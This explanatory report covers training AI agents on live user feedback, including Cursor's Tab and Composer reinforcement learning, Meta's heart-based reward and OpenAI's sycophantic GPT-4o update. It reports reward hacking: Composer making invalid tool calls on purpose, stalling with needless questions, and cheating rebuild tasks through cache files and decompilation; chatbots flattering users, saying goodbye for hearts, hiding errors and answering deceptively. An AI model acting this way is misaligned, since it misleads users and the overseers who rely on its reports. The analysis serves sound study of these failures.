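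The precision of self-distillation depends on the form of the feedback. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems and varied the feedback its teacher received. The trained model answered 35.8% of attempts correctly when the feedback was a critique that repeated the correct steps and fixed the wrong one, and 30.6% when it was a complete reference solution. The reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in correct answers, because it was worded differently. A bare remark that a step was correct had a similar effect. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In conversations, a user's "I asked for one word" is closer to the precise critique, while a user's own version of an email is closer to the reference solution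 and may cause changes throughout the reply.

The starting models also differed. Vicuna and Mistral date from 2023, and training them on any GPT-4o-mini reply could improve them a lot, so complaints could make less difference. Qwen3 was already better than the models in the logs.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests. They planted single errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of these errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions without being told about the feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the stronger model chose it 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. Otherwise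 it called a tie or preferred the answer that was still wrong, often one with stylistic improvements. Models seem to have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves.

With real complaints, the judge did even worse, picking the corrected revision 34% and 54% of the time. Those two figures are unreliable because the automatic check of whether a reply had been fixed agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The study still shows that a judge's preference for replies written without feedback is weak evidence that the feedback was useless. Since GPT-4 graded WildBench, the same bias could account for some of the losses there. But the study only revised answers and didn't train on them, so it can't show how much of the losses the bias explains.

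### Logs from working agents

Chat logs don't record purchases, failed commands or edited files. Agent logs can, but research on them is only beginning. *AgentBrew* (2026) describes a way to train tool-using agents on raw trajectories without checking whether they succeeded, and leaves real user logs to future work. The clearest example so far comes from the Chinese retailer JD.com. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on logs from the company's shopping agent, Jingyan.

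They first used reinforcement learning on about 6,300 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The model ranked the search results, and its reward depended on where it put the product the customer had bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. They then used self-distillation on about 7,400 replies and the customers' reactions to them. A language model labelled 66% of the reactions as adding a requirement that the agent could supposedly have inferred, 24% as rejections without a reason, and only 8% as complaints that the agent had ignored an explicit request.

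| Training | Bought product ranked first | Replies judged to resolve the customer's concern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Imitating replies from the logs | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Reactions | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then reactions | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The model learned to rank products from customers' purchases, and learned from their reactions to write replies that a judge model rated higher. Training it to imitate the original agent worked badly, possibly because the logs didn't contain that agent's reasoning. The ranking result is more reliable than the reply result because it is based on what people bought. But customers are more likely to buy what an agent recommends, so the model may have partly learned to predict the original agent's recommendations.

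One published example raises doubts about the trained model's replies. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day. The original agent offered several, including sets from NASA Marvel and Playboy, all marked as arriving the next day, and the customer left. The trained model again recommended sets from both brands, with a note about 30-minute delivery, and the judge marked the concern as resolved. The example doesn't show whether these were the same products or whether the note was true, and an agent that had learned to offer unfounded reassurance would have received the same mark.

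In programming, another signal is whether the user keeps the agent's code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them. About 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved work. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the saved code, and 56% where people and agents wrote it together. But an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the first group. Developers may keep more code when they check it less, so training an agent on kept code could reward it for work that nobody has read.

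### Who is heard

All of these signals come from people who did something the log could record. Suppose an agent gives short explanations to 1,000 people, of whom 900 are content and 100 want more detail. If 40 of the 100 ask for more and only 9 of the 900 ask for something even shorter, requests for longer answers outnumber requests for shorter ones by more than four to one. Training on these requests would make the agent worse for most of its users. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

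Users who say nothing mostly drop out of the training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't use the 6,000 conversations in which the user sent no follow-up message, although some of those users were presumably satisfied and others had given up. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. JD.com's purchase data leaves out everyone who didn't buy. WildChat's conversations come from people willing to share their logs in exchange for free access, and nobody knows how closely they resemble an airline's customers.

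Baumann and colleagues calculate how much missing sessions could lower their average success rating. A language model gave their recorded sessions an average of 73.2 out of 100. If a tenth of all sessions had gone unrecorded because the developer gave up, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. If three tenths were missing for that reason, it would be 51.2. The concern is realistic, since *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, points out that sessions were included only if developers saved their work, and that this favours successful sessions.

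Including more people helps with part of the problem. With the same amount of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of WildChat feedback and also found that more users made it stronger. But adding users doesn't correct the bias if they are all people who like to complain. A single model trained on all of them will also tend to serve the majority. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60% seemed to prefer expert answers, and 24% seemed to want answers a beginner could follow.

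Developers can learn about users who don't give feedback by watching what they do. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 people to carry out tasks on websites built by two language models. The participants wrote 341 comments. Gemini 3.8 identified 585 problems from recordings of their screens, with more about search and fewer about the checkout than in the comments. A coding agent repaired the websites using one source of feedback at a time, and the team fine-tuned each model on the repaired versions. In comparisons by people, the models trained on repairs based on the recordings were rated highest. The number of problems found can't fully explain this, because a model that read only the websites' code listed 2,979 problems, and its feedback led to lower ratings. The study was small and the participants were doing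 assigned tasks, but the training data included the difficulties of people who wouldn't have complained.

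## Live products: Cursor's code completion and coding agent

A company with a live product can release an updated model to some users and compare their responses with those of users who still have the old one, which researchers working from recorded conversations cannot do. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has published unusually detailed accounts of training this way. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had bought the company. Smith (2026) reported for DevOps.com, in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, that SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build by early December. Cursor ran the experiments before the sale.

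### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the editor displays the prediction if the model is confident enough. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company learns a great deal about what users accept without asking them.

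Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is to add a second model that estimates how likely the user is to accept each suggestion and hides those with a low chance of acceptance. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used such a filter in 2022. The filter took 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid anything that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead used the policy gradient to train the suggestion model itself not to produce suggestions that users were likely to reject.

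They illustrate the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion therefore gives a positive reward on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. More generally, rewards of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection give a threshold of $t$, so the builders can decide how much distraction an accepted suggestion is worth. At a threshold of 25%, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

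Because the policy gradient requires on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Jackson and colleagues say one such round takes between an hour and a half and two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected many fewer. For example, if users had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, they would have accepted 250 out of every 1,000 and rejected 750. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 253 and reject 537. Tab mostly learned to hold back suggestions that people didn't want, which the reward encouraged. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code was better.

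### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is Cursor's own model for its coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs terminal commands at a developer's request. Most of its training uses simulated coding sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that simulations can reproduce a developer's computer quite well, but not the developer who directs the work and judges the result. A language model can simulate the developer, but it will get some of the behavior wrong. They therefore added training on real users, which they call real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

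A cycle begins when Cursor deploys a checkpoint. The editor records how users respond to it, and software converts these responses into rewards, using billions of tokens of interaction. The training system then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. The new checkpoint must pass *regression tests*, which check whether it has become worse at anything the company measures. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the next cycle can begin. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions of Composer in one day.

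The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose a checkpoint edits code too readily, and users' reactions favour asking a question first. One update may be enough to correct this. If the team kept training on the same conversations, each further update would push the model towards more questions, even if users already found that it asked too many, because the old data doesn't include their reactions to the corrected version. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training is more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

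The feedback is also noisy because a developer may discard good code after a change of plan or keep bad code when rushed, so each update needs a large batch of data. A small company will find it hard to collect that much data in a short cycle. If Cursor can collect enough interactions in an hour, a product with a hundredth of its traffic needs about four days. Self-distillation might suit such a company better, since it worked well with older data in Fallah and colleagues' experiment.

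### Testing a model that changes several times a day

The regression tests include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from Cursor engineers' work. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool traces finished code back to the request that led to it, which gives the team a realistic task and a solution. The requests are short and often ambiguous. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median description is 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench, a public test. Jain's team replaces tasks every few months as people start using agents for different work.

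Even a good test suite can miss a slow decline. Suppose the tests can't detect a drop smaller than one percentage point, and every update lowers the model's true score by 0.1 points. No checkpoint will look worse than the one before it, yet after 30 updates, or about six days, the model will have lost three points. Comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the decline.

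Jain also reports that live comparisons reveal problems that CursorBench misses, such as code that passes an automatic grader but is worse to work with. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how alarms are also used after release to monitor the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. An alarm goes off when a tool produces too many unexplained errors, or when ordinary errors rise well above the usual level for that tool and model. Ordinary errors are compared with their usual level because a search that times out, for example, may indicate a fault in the tool or just a very large codebase.

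### What the A/B test showed

Cognitive Kernel's builders never compared their model before and after its second stage. Cursor did make a live comparison, using Composer 1.5. The company ran an A/B test in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. Jackson and colleagues report three results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
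| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

Heule and Katz describe two measures Cursor uses when it tests the harness. The first is the fraction of the agent's changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. The second is user satisfaction, which a language model judges from the user's next messages. If the user goes on to another feature, the agent probably did its job, and if the user pastes in an error report, it probably didn't.

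All three changes are improvements, and they come from people doing their own work, which makes them better evidence than any simulated preference. However, Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, error bars or starting rates. If users kept 60% of the edits before and the increase is relative, they kept about 61.4% afterwards. A standard test would need around 20,000 edits from each version to detect a difference that small reliably, and more if many came from the same developers. Cursor almost certainly has that much traffic, so I expect chance to be a smaller problem than the choice of measures.

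The measures also overlap with the training signal. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so a rise in the share of edits that users keep shows that training improved something close to its target. That is a real achievement with live users, but it isn't an independent check on code quality. OpenAI also had favourable A/B tests before it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

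### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid low rewards instead of doing better work. In the first, the training system originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward.

Training could reinforce broken calls that never appeared in the training data, probably because leaving an example out has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero. Suppose the average reward across all requests is 0.6, and the agent succeeds at a certain hard kind of task only 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A genuine attempt at that task then has an average advantage of −0.4, so updates make genuine attempts less likely. Broken calls are never penalised,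 so they gain some of the probability that genuine attempts lose. On easy tasks, genuine attempts have a positive advantage, so the problem doesn't arise.

Cursor's reinforcement learning initially left out broken tool calls, so the model wasn't penalized for making them. Cursor fixed this by including those calls in the training data as negative examples. Filtered imitation doesn't have this loophole, because it only makes the examples it keeps more likely. ROME's builders could likewise mask failed tool calls during supervised fine-tuning without encouraging them.

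In the second, subtler case, Composer was penalised for bad edits but not for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, asking more questions never became a disadvantage, and the agent edited less and less.

Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula, but Tab's simplified reward shows how such a problem can arise. Under that reward, an edit with a 15% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.10, while a question, like an empty suggestion, gets 0. A reward of 0 makes sense for Tab, since showing nothing doesn't inconvenience the programmer. But a needless question from an agent takes up the developer's time and leaves the job undone. If each question carried a penalty of 0.15, the agent would score higher by attempting any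 edit with more than a 10% chance of acceptance than by asking. A fixed penalty would also discourage useful questions, though, unless the agent got enough credit for the better edit that followed.

The team noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. It then changed the reward function, and the editing rate stabilised.

This case also affects how to read the A/B test. Suppose an agent makes 80 edits for 100 requests and users keep 48 of them, or 60%. If it learns to avoid the harder jobs, it might make 50 edits, with users keeping 35, or 70%. The share of kept edits has gone up, and users probably wait less, but the agent has done less useful work. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's results, but the published table would be more convincing if it included the share of requests that led to an edit.

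### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any fault in how the company collects responses, interprets them or turns them into rewards. But they argue that such hacks are harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which alerts the company to the fault.

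In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led Cursor's research on Composer 2, says that models can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and use tricks in the simulation that they don't use in production. He gives no figures for how often this happens. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the two environments.

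Cursor's two cases fit the argument less well. Users surely disliked needless questions, but the reward favoured them until engineers changed it. Users' reactions to broken tool calls couldn't affect training either, because the system had discarded those examples. Jackson and colleagues say they found the second hack through monitoring, but don't explain how they found the first. Real users can only correct a model if the company records their displeasure and the reward reflects it.

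Developers also have to notice a fault for their feedback to reflect it. If the agent edits the wrong file or the program crashes, the developer will usually complain or undo the edit, and Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour. But suppose the agent writes a password-reset page that works when the developer tries it but also accepts links that should have expired. If the developer keeps the code, this counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures. The security flaws in Baumann and colleagues' recorded sessions show that this concern is realistic. Booking agents trained with simulated users exploited the same weakness by hiding errors from users.

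Builders could learn more from signals that arrive later. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, suggested checking whether the code survives review, whether it is still running two months later and how many incidents it has caused. But a company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would go through almost 300 versions in two months, so this information would come far too late for an on-policy update. Builders could still use it to find out whether their faster signals reward bad code.

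Cursor has reported one study with later outcomes of this kind. It compared organisations that already used the editor with others that didn't, after the agent became the default. The rate at which teams merged changes into their shared code rose by 39% relative to the comparison group. The share they later reversed didn't change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. These last two results are mildly reassuring about serious faults, although neither would reflect a security flaw that nobody has found. The study also measured the effect of having an agent, not of training one on users' reactions.

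Simulated training has an advantage here because builders can run hidden tests that check things a user would never try. The two kinds of training complement each other, and Cursor uses both. Jackson and colleagues expect the live signal to become clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But users will also give feedback less often, which will make it harder to keep the cycle short.

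### Later Composer models

Composer improved considerably in the following months, but the published accounts don't attribute this to feedback from live users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, first on more code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. A company can therefore gain a lot from training in a close copy of its product before release.

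Unwanted behaviour appeared in the simulations too. Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. The team added rewards to discourage these habits as it noticed them. The team also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, and whether it leaves the code alone when a developer has only asked a question. Such tests could help detect an agent that asks too many questions or edits too readily.

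Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes training with short written hints, much like Wang and colleagues' method for personal assistants. For example, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the team adds a list of the available tools at that point. This lets them correct only that turn, even though a single mistake among hundreds of tool calls would hardly affect the final reward. The published example relies on an error message from the environment, so it doesn't show whether hints drawn from users' complaints would work as well.

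The model also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, and it found new ways to cheat. In some tasks, it had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, it worked out the missing function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these cases with agentic monitoring tools. The company could catch the cheating without any users because it had the complete record of what the model did.

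Cursor has since used data from its product to train a larger model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. The training mixture included trillions of tokens of recorded interactions between developers and agents. This is a slower way to learn from use than Composer's five-hour cycle, and the records come from many different models.

### Microsoft Foundry's slower loop

Microsoft offers its customers a more cautious approach. In November 2026, it added what it calls a continuous-improvement loop to Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes four steps. A team first defines what a good answer looks like, then identifies a recurring failure in the records of live use and tests a possible fix. Finally, it compares the fixed agent with the live version and decides whether to release it. Agent Optimizer, the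 tool that proposes fixes, never changes a live agent automatically.

Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* gives the example of a shop's assistant that recommends changing an order before checking whether the order is eligible. Every tool call succeeds, so a system that checks only for software errors will miss the fault. Someone can find it by comparing many conversations with the shop's rules.

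Foundry's optimizer mostly doesn't change the model's weights. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), it proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, its skills (reusable written procedures) and the choice of model. Both the optimizer and Foundry's training options were still in preview. A manager can read a new instruction such as "check eligibility first" and immediately understand its purpose. Nobody can inspect the difference between two Composer checkpoints that way, and a company that releases several a day has to rely on automatic tests. Cursor's method can teach habits that are hard to put into words, but changes made with Microsoft's method are easier to understand and undo.

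Human approval is only as good as the standard the team sets in the first step. If the team defines a good answer as one that customers rate highly, it may carefully test and approve a change that makes the agent flatter customers.

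## A failed update: GPT-4o in April 2025

Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version did well in tests, users in a trial liked it, and staff approved the release. After its release, it flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took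 about 24 hours.

Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### How a new reward changes the order

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Each major update combines many small changes that staff have tested separately. The April update included changes to memory, to the freshness of the data and to the use of feedback, with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

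A new reward can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but the simplest possibility is a weighted sum,

$$R = m + w\,u,$$

where $m$ is the main reward, $u$ is the reward from user ratings and $w$ is the weight on those ratings. Suppose someone wants to leave her job and put her savings into a café. A candid reply points out that her forecast doesn't cover the rent, while a flattering one calls the plan brave. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

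| Reply | $m$ | $u$ | Total, $w=0$ | Total, $w=0.2$ | Total, $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

The main reward is 0.2 higher for the candid reply throughout. User ratings are 0.6 higher for the flattering one, so the flattering reply scores higher overall once $w$ exceeds 0.2/0.6, or one third.

Testing each change separately can miss this. At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply is still ahead by 0.08. If another change in the same update gives the flattering reply an extra 0.1, that change alone would also leave the candid reply ahead, but the two changes together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.02. This would fit OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

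The sum also suggests that the damage would appear on questions without clear right answers. On a mathematics question, the main reward clearly separates right answers from wrong ones, and ratings are unlikely to reverse the order. On a question about a quarrel with a friend, the main reward may give two quite different replies almost the same score. If the scores differ by only 0.02, a weight of 0.04 is enough to put the flattering reply first. A model could therefore become much more sycophantic while its scores in mathematics and programming stayed the same.

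### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta has published the results of giving user approval more weight in a live product. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts and fixing the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

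| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increase of 28% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

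The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so turn after turn to people who were still writing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

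The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues conclude that training on hearts can please users while maintaining helpfulness and safety. This is reasonable for the version with the lower weight, but hardly for one that lost 16% of its helpfulness score.

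They also suggest using the heart predictor to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They recommend combining it with separate checks on facts, helpfulness and safety. Those checks are essential, because users in the trial liked the GPT-4o update and a good predictor of approval would probably have passed it too.

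### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Results from its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but in this case the model itself behaved badly with sincere users. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

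The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same ratings, so a favourable result was likely whether or not the replies were better for people. Cursor's A/B test had a similar overlap, but a developer who keeps bad code may see the program fail, while someone who enjoys being told she is right may never have a reason to change her rating.

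In the remaining check, experienced staff talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results from tests and users over these impressions, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of that investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake. He is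 probably right about this release. A company can't let every vague doubt stop an update, but OpenAI could have delayed this one long enough to test the doubt, for example by comparing how often the old and new versions endorsed the same bad plans.

### How much of it did the ratings cause?

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward. The company published no reward weights or test scores, and no comparison with a version trained without the new reward, which would be the most direct evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the flattery may have come from those instructions instead of the model's training. OpenAI also says that memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no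 evidence of a general effect.

The problem also seems to predate the update. In March, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation.

User approval had also influenced GPT-4o before April. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) that OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. According to passages quoted in a post of the same title by the blogger ziyunli, early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in science or reasoning, and some staff warned that relying on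 them too much could make the model unsafe. But the method greatly increased daily use. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that the increase was "like a 'wow' bump".

These reports rely partly on unnamed sources. If accurate, they add evidence that training on approval made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but make it less likely that the thumbs reward did so by itself. Experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings show that training on them can produce harmful flattery in small models, but can't show how much the thumbs reward contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

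The comparison with an agent that learns from use is also imperfect. GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a chat assistant, and OpenAI had released only five major updates to it in about a year. Staff could try each update before release and go back to a stable older version. The failure is good evidence that approval ratings and A/B tests can miss a harmful change, even when people review the results. It does not show how often this would happen to an agent that updates several times a day.

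### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and let volunteers try some models early. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies train their models.

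OpenAI did change the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. This adds a new term to the weighted sum, this time one that favours candour. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones. So GPT-4o was still quite sycophantic months after the rollback. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only what the scorer detects. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a different scorer for the final measurements.

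OpenAI made a related change that matters more for agents. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks the model couldn't complete, sometimes with tools that were switched off or returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting failure. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. The booking agent whose call has failed is in the same situation, and here the reward favours an honest report. The method works because the builders broke the tool themselves, so they know whether the model's report is true.

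### Would a bad sycophancy score stop a release now?

OpenAI hasn't given up on user ratings. In December 2025, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. Users had also protested when GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI said in a post cited by Fortune (2026) that it had considered their preference for the old model's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A warm reply can still be honest, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked its warmth or its flattery.

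In its first account of the update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. In a Stanford experiment with 2,405 people, published in March 2026, those who had talked to a flattering AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"). A reward for return visits could therefore encourage the same flattery as a reward for thumbs up.

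In a later experiment with a similar result, Hall and Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. People preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, but felt they learned more from one that challenged them. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees") that a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings had almost the same effects as the agreeable one.

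Release testing has improved since then. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. In the published example, OpenAI looked for forbidden content, but the same method could compare how often two versions flatter users, without waiting for anyone to rate their replies.

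OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests that determine whether the company's own staff may use a model as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them after a security incident, for a model with dangerous hacking skills. The company also tests whether the model discourages emotional reliance in users under 18, and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor. These tests don't show that OpenAI would now stop a popular update because of a poor sycophancy score. Stronger evidence would be a published limit on that score, or a release that OpenAI held back because a model exceeded that limit.
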